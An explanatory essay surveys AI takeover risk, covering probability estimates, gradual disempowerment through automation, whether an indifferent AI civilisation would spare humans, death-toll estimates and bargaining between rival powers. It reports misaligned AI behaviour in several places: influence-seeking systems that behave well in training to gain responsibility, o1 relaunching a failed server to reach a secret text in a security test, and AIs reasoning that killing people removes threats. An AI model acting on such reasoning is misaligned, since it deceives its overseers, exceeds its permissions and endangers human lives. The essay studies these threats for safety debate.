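The most prominent recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

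Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% over one year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). If both estimates assume the same conditions, the risk would have to rise to about 25% a year in the second and third years.

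In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is higher than the 10% because an AI that could overthrow a government might not try. Geoffrey Hinton, who organised the lectures, also warned at them that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

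Others find the case for such numbers weak. Thorstad's 2026 objection to the instrumental convergence argument gives no probability, so it is compatible with a small but still worrying risk of takeover. Amadori and colleagues reported a 0% estimate of extinction risk for Yann LeCun in 2026, but this is not directly comparable with Christiano's figures because people could survive a takeover.

Christiano's estimates also concern control of Earth, and the definition does not require a single AI to be in charge. Several AI systems with different goals could take power from humans together, then compete for the rest of the Solar System or reach an agreement over it.

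## How AI could spread through the economy without a takeover

People could also lose control of Earth without anyone seizing it. Firms and governments could replace human workers one task at a time because machines did the work better or more cheaply. Each step could be legal and popular. But workers would earn a shrinking share of income, officials would leave more decisions to machines, and eventually the economy and the state might run without people's work or consent.

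### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. People exert some influence deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but much of their influence takes no effort, because companies need customers and workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century.

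AI could replace people in nearly all of these roles. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose less by neglecting schools or ignoring protests. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated weapons would not need their agreement. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison shows a risk but not a certainty, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway's government does, however, still need its citizens' work and taxes.

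Competition would make the change hard to resist. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and countries that held back would fear falling behind militarily. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines more necessary.

People might still grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of a much larger economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and housing because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their labour or taxes.

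*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Voters who lost their jobs might interrupt that progress, but they would have to act while their governments still needed them, and a country that acted alone could fall behind the others.

### Companies that trade mainly with each other

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web". Software that automates management spreads through nearly every industry, because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, start trading with each other and eventually need nothing from anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators who look for harm to consumers find none.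 By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate to keep up with the companies. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives the process, whoever carries out each step. Critch compares such processes to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Similarly, making one AI system safe or closing one company would leave the pressure in place.

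The last step of the story is the least certain. Governments already limit profitable kinds of pollution, and the companies could make Earth uninhabitable only if governments stopped enforcing such limits. Critch suggests that this could happen if countries with loose rules attracted the automated companies and boomed, so that stricter countries had to relax their own rules or lose importance. Eventually a government would be able to stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

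### Good results on the wrong measures

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes much more easily than to prevent crime, and the AI may lower that figure by suppressing complaints. Investors may see their profits rise on paper while AI advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, though, people would need AI to find the failures, and they would have to train that AI on measurable goals too.

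Christiano also worries about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well in training because good results lead people to give it more responsibility. Developers therefore could not easily tell it from a system that shared their aims. Many such systems might do useful work for years. Then a war or a serious cyberattack could make so many automated systems fail at once that people could not recover, and the influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

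Christiano thinks these dangers arise if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Even if developers succeeded, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe could still occur, because a perfectly obedient AI worker still makes a human worker unnecessary. Their success also would not stop Critch's production web unless governments reduced the pressure on companies to outproduce each other.

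Any of these changes could become permanent. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI systems. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

### When a wage no longer covers the cost of living

The usual reason to expect people to keep their jobs is comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in whatever work they give up least to do, even if someone else is better at everything. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives the example of an hour-long medical appointment in which an AI produces $1,000 of value and a human doctor $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient.

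The doctor keeps the job because computing power is scarce. As Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the principle does not guarantee that such a job pays enough to live on.

Suppose an AI does five times as much in an hour as a person. An employer will then pay the person at most a fifth of the price of an hour of AI labour. The person needs $15 per working hour to live, including $10 for things that depend mainly on land and energy, such as food, housing and heating. An hour of AI labour uses $1 of land and energy, and the rest of its price pays for hardware. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens when AI becomes cheaper and land and energy become three times as expensive.

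| Situation | Hardware, per AI hour | Land and energy, per AI hour | Price of an AI hour | Highest human wage | Cost of living, per working hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is scarce | $499 | $1 | $500 | $100 | $15 |
| AI gets cheaper | $99 | $1 | $100 | $20 | $15 |
| Land and energy triple in price | $99 | $3 | $102 | $20.40 | $35 |
| AI gets cheaper again | $17 | $3 | $20 | $4 | $35 |

In the last row, the person still has a comparative advantage, and an employer would still gain by hiring them for less than $4 an hour. They just couldn't live on it. A wage covers the cost of living only if

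P/m ≥ c,

where P is the price of an hour of AI labour, m is how many times more the AI produces and c is the person's cost of living per working hour. In the example, the person uses ten times as much land and energy as the AI and produces a fifth as much. If hardware became almost free, no price of land and energy would let the person live on a wage.

Smith accepts that AI could make food and fuel unaffordable by bidding up the price of energy. Smith and Barnett disagree mostly about whether anything will limit the supply of AI without also limiting people. Smith thinks chip production might, because the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Smith also favours laws that keep data centres from taking too much land and energy.

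Barnett's long-run argument rests on resources that nobody can make more of. Output is

Y = A L<sup>a</sup> K<sup>b</sup> W<sup>c</sup>,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (people and AIs together), K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, with c now standing for the importance of land. If labour and capital both grow while land does not, output grows more slowly than the number of workers, and wages fall unless technology improves fast enough.

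Wages could take a long time to fall below subsistence. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%. At that share, a millionfold increase in labour and capital would only halve wages, and doubling productivity would cancel the fall. But Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Barnett also expects technological progress to run into physical limits, and guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, though people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

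Some work might keep its value because a human does it. The economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell discuss this "relational sector" in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sport and companionship, but compares people in these jobs to horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

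### What current economic data can show

If machines were starting to replace workers, capital's share of income would tend to rise. Trammell and Patel note that this share has historically been between 20% and 40% in developed countries, but has recently reached 44% in US businesses outside farming. The rise could have other causes, such as people spending more on things that take a lot of equipment to produce.

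We can infer very little about the long run from these figures. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. Good wages today would therefore not prove that people are safe, and office workers could have a bad decade without people becoming unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses how to tell whether capital is starting to reproduce itself without labour, which would be a more direct sign of full automation.

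### Living on capital

People who could not earn a living might still own the machines. Trammell and Patel expect that ownership to make some of these people extraordinarily rich. Until now, extra machines have raised wages, because each machine needed people to work with it. Once robots and AI can do all the work, nearly all income goes to whoever owns them.

Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the public shares that American households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they have. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth.

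Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing, because the rich save more and have access to better investments. If two families started with equal wealth, and one's grew by 20% a year and the other's by 15%, the first would be about 70 times as rich after a century. The poorer family could no longer catch up by working. Poor countries would have the same problem, since cheap labour would no longer attract investment.

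Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital in every country. A much lower tax would keep everyone comfortable. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a tax of 1% of output would raise ten times today's world output. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, sees nothing wrong with one person owning a galaxy if everyone else is rich and safe. The stronger argument for limiting inequality is that very rich people could use their wealth to take political power.

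In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero, because that would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people, or capital to grow for ever relative to labour. For capital to keep growing, its return must cover what savers want for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, plus the value that machines lose through wear and obsolescence, perhaps 30% a year. An industry that doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, would easily earn that much, but only until it ran short of room or materials. Capital might then take 70% or 80% of income instead of all of it.

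Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means they will build only machines that return at least 10% before tax. They build fewer machines, and wages fall. This objection matters most while people live on wages, and much less once taxes or dividends provide most of their income.

Owners could also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine someone with equal investments in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, it will hold twice as much of their capital as the first after about a decade if the annual return is 5%, but within a year if the return is 100%. Machines might even work in international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction.

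### Whether the owners would stay human

Many replies to Trammell and Patel question whether people would keep owning the capital. Beren's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AIs would know better than people which kinds to buy. A person who held shares in every company of 2026 might own very little of the capital that mattered in 2060.

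Suppose the law lets AIs own property, and they begin with 1% of all capital. If their holdings grow by 20% a year and people's by 15%, AIs will own half of all capital after 108 years and 98% after 200. This would require no theft, and people would be disempowered only relative to AIs, since they would get richer throughout. AIs might not need legal ownership to control this capital if people left every investment decision to them.

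Property rights also depend on someone enforcing them. Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence, and points out that groups without power have often lost their wealth. If AIs had property rights, they could keep respecting each other's while taking what humans owned.

Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power without being useful, because anyone who can cause enough destruction also has to be taken seriously, and AI might put biological weapons within many people's reach. Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, a government would have a strong reason to keep fewer people or to control them more tightly. Kulveit's reply is convincing about a fully automated state. People would have to secure rights and shares before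 then, while they could still use strikes, elections and control over electricity as leverage.

One commenter on Beren's essay thinks the loss of human control is probably inevitable, but argues that a peaceful handover to AIs would not necessarily be bad.

### Competition and the things people value

The AIs that came to dominate the economy might themselves have to give up a great deal. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisations but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about.

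The wage example shows how this could happen. In its last row, an hour of AI labour sells for $20 and costs $20 to provide. An AI that spent one hour in ten on music would earn an average of $18 an hour, too little to cover its hardware and electricity. Its owner would replace it with one that never stopped working. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a similar economy of emulated human brains, where copying is so cheap that wages fall to about the cost of running a copy.

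Hanson does not think such a life would necessarily be bad. Scott Alexander disagrees, in a post that Slate Star Codex Abridged reproduces. He expects that if minds can edit themselves and each other, competition will remove love, family, art and hobbies, because none of them is the most productive use of time. He suspects that Bostrom has an even greater worry, that consciousness itself might be unproductive.

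Competition could also remove moral limits on AIs. In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Sotala suggests that AIs free to ignore human life and property might defeat AIs that respect both. Sotala compares the less constrained AIs to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of genetic material that shrank to a fraction of their length in the laboratory because shorter strands copied faster. Dan Hendrycks argues more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and that AI systems could have all three. Competing companies and armies would then tend to spread the AIs that were best at gaining influence, including selfish ones.

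Selection does not always favour ruthless AIs. While people are the customers, an AI that cheats them may lose business to one that doesn't. Competition also forces an AI to give up luxuries only if it has nothing to spare. If the musical AI owned land that brought in $2 an hour, it could keep playing. Its share of the economy would shrink if its rivals reinvested more, but it would survive as long as it kept its property rights.

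Bostrom argues that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits help future beings survive and multiply. It might support minds with other interests and tax those that did nothing but work. It would have to cover every serious competitor, since an economy that refused to join could reinvest what the others spent on interests such as music and eventually outgrow them.

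## What an indifferent civilisation would do to humans

Machines that came to dominate Earth, whether by force or through competition, might give no weight to human interests. Such a civilisation could ignore people without harming them, harm them as a side effect of using resources they need, or get rid of them because they could interfere with its plans.

An indifferent civilisation would leave people unharmed only while the things they need are not worth taking. It would take farmland, for example, if the land were worth more to it than the resources needed to take it, including those needed to overcome resistance. Neglect can turn into harm without any change of attitude, because better technology tends to make such things more valuable to the civilisation and easier to take.

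The condition for killing people deliberately is different. Let R be the loss the civilisation expects if people remain free to act against it, and let K be the loss it would incur by killing them. Killing them would leave the civilisation better off if R > K, unless it could make them harmless at a smaller loss, for example by surveillance.

### Lessons from other species

According to one optimistic argument, a powerful misaligned AI would probably leave humans alive, because unequal species rarely wipe each other out. On this view, relations between such species fall into mutualism, avoidance and indifference.

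In mutualism, both sides benefit. Humans could exterminate bees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. An AI might find people useful too. If it wanted a rare orchid, it might pay people to look for one instead of building robots. People can't hire ants to inspect narrow spaces because they can't communicate with ants, but an AI could talk to people.

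Two sides that could hurt each other often avoid each other. Swimmers keep away from jellyfish because killing them all would take far more effort. Rival companies and criminal gangs often divide a market for similar reasons. An AI that needed electricity might build its own power supply if seizing everyone else's would start a long fight.

People are usually indifferent to plankton, and an AI focused on mastering Go might pay people just as little attention. Indifference can kill, as when people clear a rainforest, but on this argument it rarely does.

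Its most important claim is that greater capability would leave these proportions unchanged. A more capable AI could kill people more easily, but it could also avoid them or cooperate with them more easily, so capability alone would give no reason to expect more killing.

But G changes as a species becomes more capable, because the species finds uses for more of its environment and so has more reasons to displace others. The sunlight on a meadow is worth little to a hunter, more to a farmer and still more to someone who can make solar panels. People now farm almost half of the world's habitable land, and habitat loss is the biggest threat to wildlife on land, although few farmers want to drive any species extinct.

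The damage also depends on how much of a habitat disappears. Ecologists often estimate the number of species that an area can support as

S = cA<sup>z</sup>,

where A is the area, c is a constant and z is typically about 0.25. By this rule, losing half of a habitat eventually eliminates about 16% of its species, losing 90% eliminates 44%, and losing 99% eliminates 68%. An observer who counted species after the first half had gone would find most of them alive and might conclude that powerful neighbours are fairly safe. The bees, jellyfish and plankton in the optimistic argument all live on a planet that people only partly use. A civilisation that took all the sunlight would leave them no habitat.

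Mutualism can also break down when one partner becomes more capable, as it did for most horses once people had cars. An AI that could build a better worker from the same materials would have no economic reason to keep a human one, even if humans still had a comparative advantage in some tasks. The comparison with bees therefore fits best while machines still depend on human labour, as they do at first in Potapov's scenario.

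### What it would cost to spare Earth

Earth intercepts a fraction of the Sun's light equal to

(r/2d)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>,

where r is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), compares this share to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Keeping human bodies running would take much less. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

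Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm could lose more sunlight than this, because the Sun is a wide disc and not a point. To leave Earth in full sunlight, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres across, or 14 millionths of the swarm's area. This is 30,000 times the share of sunlight that Earth intercepts. But most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it.

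The swarm's waste heat would be a bigger problem for people. If the swarm turned all its captured light into heat and radiated it evenly in every direction, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. If the swarm also blocked all sunlight, Earth would be dark but warm, and crops would die because plants cannot live on infrared. Leaving a gap for sunlight would add that energy to the infrared and warm Earth by 50°C or more. The builders would therefore have to leave a gap and direct the heat away from Earth.

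An indifferent civilisation might want Earth more for its material than for the sunlight it receives. Earth contains about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. It is a poor place to start, because completely dismantling it against its own gravity would take about seven times as much energy per kilogram as dismantling Mercury. But a civilisation that had used up the asteroids and Mercury might still want Earth's metal.

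It might want the Sun's matter too. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. The essay cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who showed that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. A civilisation that took the Sun apart could still light Earth artificially. Fusing about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> kilograms of hydrogen, or two parts in 100 billion of the Sun's mass, would supply enough energy for five billion years.

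For a patient civilisation that wants to reach other galaxies, the main drawback of sparing humans may be delay. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the comments, Greenblatt adds that leaving Earth intact and doing more of the growth in space would probably also delay expansion by less than a year, and at most by about three years.

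Armstrong and Sandberg's figures show what a year is worth. Their fastest probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, out to about 13 billion light years. That range shrinks by roughly one light year every year, so a year's delay loses about

3/(1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>-10</sup>

of the galaxies, which is about one galaxy. This agrees with Greenblatt's estimate that sparing Earth would cost less than a billionth of all the resources the AIs could ever reach. Keeping people as uploads, meaning digital copies of their brains, might cost only a trillionth.

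People who had built one superintelligence might build another. In the forum discussion of Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, one commenter suggests that killing everyone could be simpler than preventing this forever. Another replies that ruling AIs could assign many small, superintelligent police drones to each person. The drones would stop anyone from building a dangerous machine but otherwise leave people free and very rich, and they would use a tiny fraction of the Solar System's resources. But killing everyone might use even less, and an AI with no concern for people would choose between the two on that basis.

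### Why early industry could be more dangerous

A galaxy-spanning civilisation could spare Earth by giving up less than a billionth of its resources. But a young industry on Earth would give up half of the land it could use if it left half of the planet's land to people.

Heat would also limit what could share the planet with people. If industry adds heat equal to a fraction f of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the average surface temperature eventually rises by roughly

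ΔT = 288[(1 + f)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

degrees. The table starts from today's energy use of about 18 terawatts.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming | Doublings from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | 6 |
| 10% | 7°C | 9 |
| 100% | 54°C | 13 |

If industry doubled every month, it would reach the last row of the table in little over a year. The formula leaves out changes in ice, cloud and water vapour, and the oceans would delay the full warming by decades. The formula applies to nuclear power and to energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

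At this stage, an AI loses much more by holding back if it has competitors. A lone, patient AI that delays for a month loses about a twelfth of a galaxy out of four billion. If industry doubles every month and a rival keeps growing, the same delay leaves the AI half as large as its rival. Greenblatt lists a race between AIs that cannot coordinate as one reason why slight concern for people might not save them. Another is impatience, because an AI that cares mostly about the near future would see even a month's delay as a large loss. An AI might also never get round to sparing people, as human organisations often neglect easy, minor aims that have little to do with their main work.

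People also threaten an AI most during this same period, when they can still bomb its data centres or train a competitor, so R is at its highest. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have good reason to release a lethal virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt answers that human coups usually kill few people, and that if an AI's power was already growing, mass killing might only provoke a stronger response. Other commenters doubt the comparison with coups, because coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI may not.

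People could probably no longer threaten a Dyson swarm by the time it was nearly complete. If the swarm's area doubled every seven months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, Earth would have lost 1% of its sunlight about four years before completion and half of it seven months before. A civilisation that cared slightly about people could then easily leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, or at least build shelters. The swarm would therefore mainly endanger people if the civilisation had no concern for them, unlike early industry, which could kill people despite some concern.

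### Whether slight concern would be enough

Suppose an AI places some value H on leaving people unharmed. It then takes what they need only if

G > C + H.

Yudkowsky disputes the view that superintelligences will leave Earth alone, even if H is zero, because the Solar System is so large. He argues that a small gain is still a gain. By analogy, Bernard Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to do it. If he gave $77 to random causes until his money ran out, he could fund only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible causes.

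Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at building an easygoing AI, which might be satisfied with a few gigawatts, because they want AIs that can solve hard problems, and training for this rewards persistence. He gives the example of a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a server to find a secret text, but the server had failed to start. The model found a way to launch a new copy of the server and made it print the text. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with a hundred different desires would want all of the Sun's energy if just one of them had no upper limit.

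Several commenters on the forum copy of Yudkowsky's essay object to the choice of Arnault. One estimates that he has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare something for others would have been right. Another argues that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a request for money. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, so the outcome in the example still depends on what the giver wants.

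Paul Christiano thinks AIs may well want people to survive, at least a little. He made the case mainly in an exchange with Nate Soares under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano argued that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. He would find it surprising if AIs turned out a million times less kind than people, because they learn from human writing and their developers reward them for appearing kind. The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with this argument "approximately in full".

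Christiano also thinks that a mind with many different preferences is more likely to have a kind one, so he is reassured by the same variety that worries Yudkowsky. Both could be right, since one AI could want unlimited energy and also have a small wish to protect people. Their fate would then depend on how the AI weighed the two.

Soares replies that slight concern might take a form that people would hate. He says that if he could satisfy the wishes of fish for $5, he might instead spend the money helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might similarly replace people with something it considered better. *Niceness is unnatural* adds that human kindness depends on many details, which would probably be different in a very different mind. Christiano answers that when most people find that someone dreads their help, they try something else.

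What happens to humans also depends heavily on whether an AI reserves a share of its resources for each thing it values or puts each resource to the use it values most. Greenblatt imagines an AI that devotes perhaps a billionth of its resources to keeping people alive, however rich it becomes. A commenter objects that many agents choose the best use for each resource. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't fill 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer an extra galaxy to saving them.

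In an example with numbers from a reader's reply to Redwood Research, an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. The deaths of eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so the AI would give up the Solar System to save them. If a year's delay made it lose a galaxy of about 100 billion stars, it would accept a delay of up to about 42 minutes to save them.

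Greenblatt replies that agents often care about more than the final arrangement of matter. Most people would refuse to kill everyone on Earth in return for a galaxy, even if they thought they could do more good with the galaxy. An AI with a similar rule against killing would spare people even if it had to give up much more in resources to do so. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the Solar System does not protect anyone, but his argument does not settle whether AIs would have such rules. Training AIs to imitate human text gives some reason to think they might. It is unknown how well those rules would survive as an AI became much more capable.

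An AI could also have strategic reasons to spare humans. For example, it might be able to trade with a distant civilisation that cared about them, or it might be in a simulation whose creators were testing it.

### Estimates of human deaths after a takeover

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Greenblatt agrees that an AI takeover would be very bad but finds it implausible that it would almost certainly kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people alive, on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

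"Takeover" here means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power instead of gaining it through deals they mostly honour. "Death" includes changing people against their will in ways they would consider as bad as dying. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and divides the risk by cause.

| Cause of death | Estimated toll | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 30% of people on average | 15% |
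| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

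The estimate for industrial expansion depends heavily on how likely AIs are to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts that chance at 85%, counting both kindness and trade, and puts the chance that a small motive would fail to protect people at 20%. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. The reader who proposed the example with stars could not justify more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that a small motive protects people to 12%.

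Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic during the discussion. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people at about 35%, and the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. Greenblatt also estimated a 35% chance that AIs would value human survival enough for its own sake to devote one ten-billionth of their resources to it, and a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so, provided that they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

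In 2023 Christiano estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In the thread *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, he attributes less than half of this risk to complete indifference. He also includes wars during the takeover, AIs that care a little but fail to coordinate, and AIs with a spiteful interest in people. If he still holds that view, his November 2026 estimate of a 10% risk of takeover over one year would imply about a 5% chance of a takeover in that year that kills billions.

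In 2026, *John Clark Levin's Shortform* returned to Greenblatt's notes. One of the higher estimates in this debate is that, on average, about 89% of people would die after a takeover. It assumes that many misaligned AIs would not calmly weigh what they would lose by sparing people against the number of galaxies they could reach. For example, an unexpected scientific discovery might overturn an AI's entire understanding of the world and lead it to kill everyone, even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

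## How powers that can harm each other might share resources

An indifferent AI may still share resources with a rival, because a fight could leave both worse off. For the arrangement to last, each side must be able to hurt the other or give it something it wants, and each needs some reason to trust the other's promises.

### Why a deal is usually possible

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to settle their dispute without fighting. The political scientist Fearon (1995) therefore asked, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, why rational states ever fight.

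Suppose two powers, A and B, both want all of the Sun's light, which we can count as a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1. On average, A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting and B gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers peace if its share is above 0.5, and B prefers peace if A's share is below 0.7. In general, both prefer a peaceful share x for A to war if

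p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < p + c<sub>B</sub>,

where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' losses from fighting. The gap between the limits equals the combined loss, here 0.2, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal.

The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided. Sunlight and asteroids are easy to divide. Supreme authority over the Solar System is harder to divide, but Fearon points out that rivals can often get round such problems with payments or by taking turns.

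### How the deal falls apart

The table keeps the loss from war at 0.1 for each side and changes what the two powers know or can do.

| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that A would win with probability 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Any share in between beats war |
| A puts its own chance at 0.8, and B puts A's chance at 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | No deal |
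| A's chance is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does | 0.65 | 0.55 | No deal that both would keep |

In the second row, the powers could solve the problem by telling each other what they know, but they have reasons to lie. Suppose A does not know whether war would do 0.1 or 0.3 of damage to B. If A demands 0.7, B will give in either way. If A demands 0.9, B will give in only if the damage would be 0.3. Otherwise they fight and A gets 0.5. A therefore expects to get more from the higher demand if it thinks the damage is more likely to be 0.3 than 0.1. This gives B a reason to claim that the damage would be 0.1 even when it would be 0.3. A knows this, so it would learn nothing from the claim.

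A power sometimes cannot prove its strength without weakening itself. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russian estimate without revealing its war plan, which would have ruined it. Similarly, an AI that had found a way into its rival's computers could not prove this without prompting the rival to repair the flaw. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes such problems to the parties' incentives and concludes that general advances in AI may not solve them by default.

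The third row describes a problem that remains even when nobody has secrets. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not make them trustworthy, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. If striking first raises a power's chance of winning by more than the combined loss from war, no division of the prize is safe. Distance between stars favours the defender and widens the range of safe deals, but powers that share one star have much less protection.

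A rising power creates a third problem, because it cannot commit to keeping its later demands modest. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.8 from next year onwards, and both sides value each year 10% less than the one before. Next year A will be able to demand 0.9 of the prize, leaving B with 0.1. If B fights now, it can expect the equivalent of 0.3 a year. If it waits, even getting the whole prize this year and 0.1 a year after that is worth only 0.19 a year, so B attacks. If A's chance were to rise only to 0.65, waiting could be worth 0.325 a year to B, and peace would be possible.

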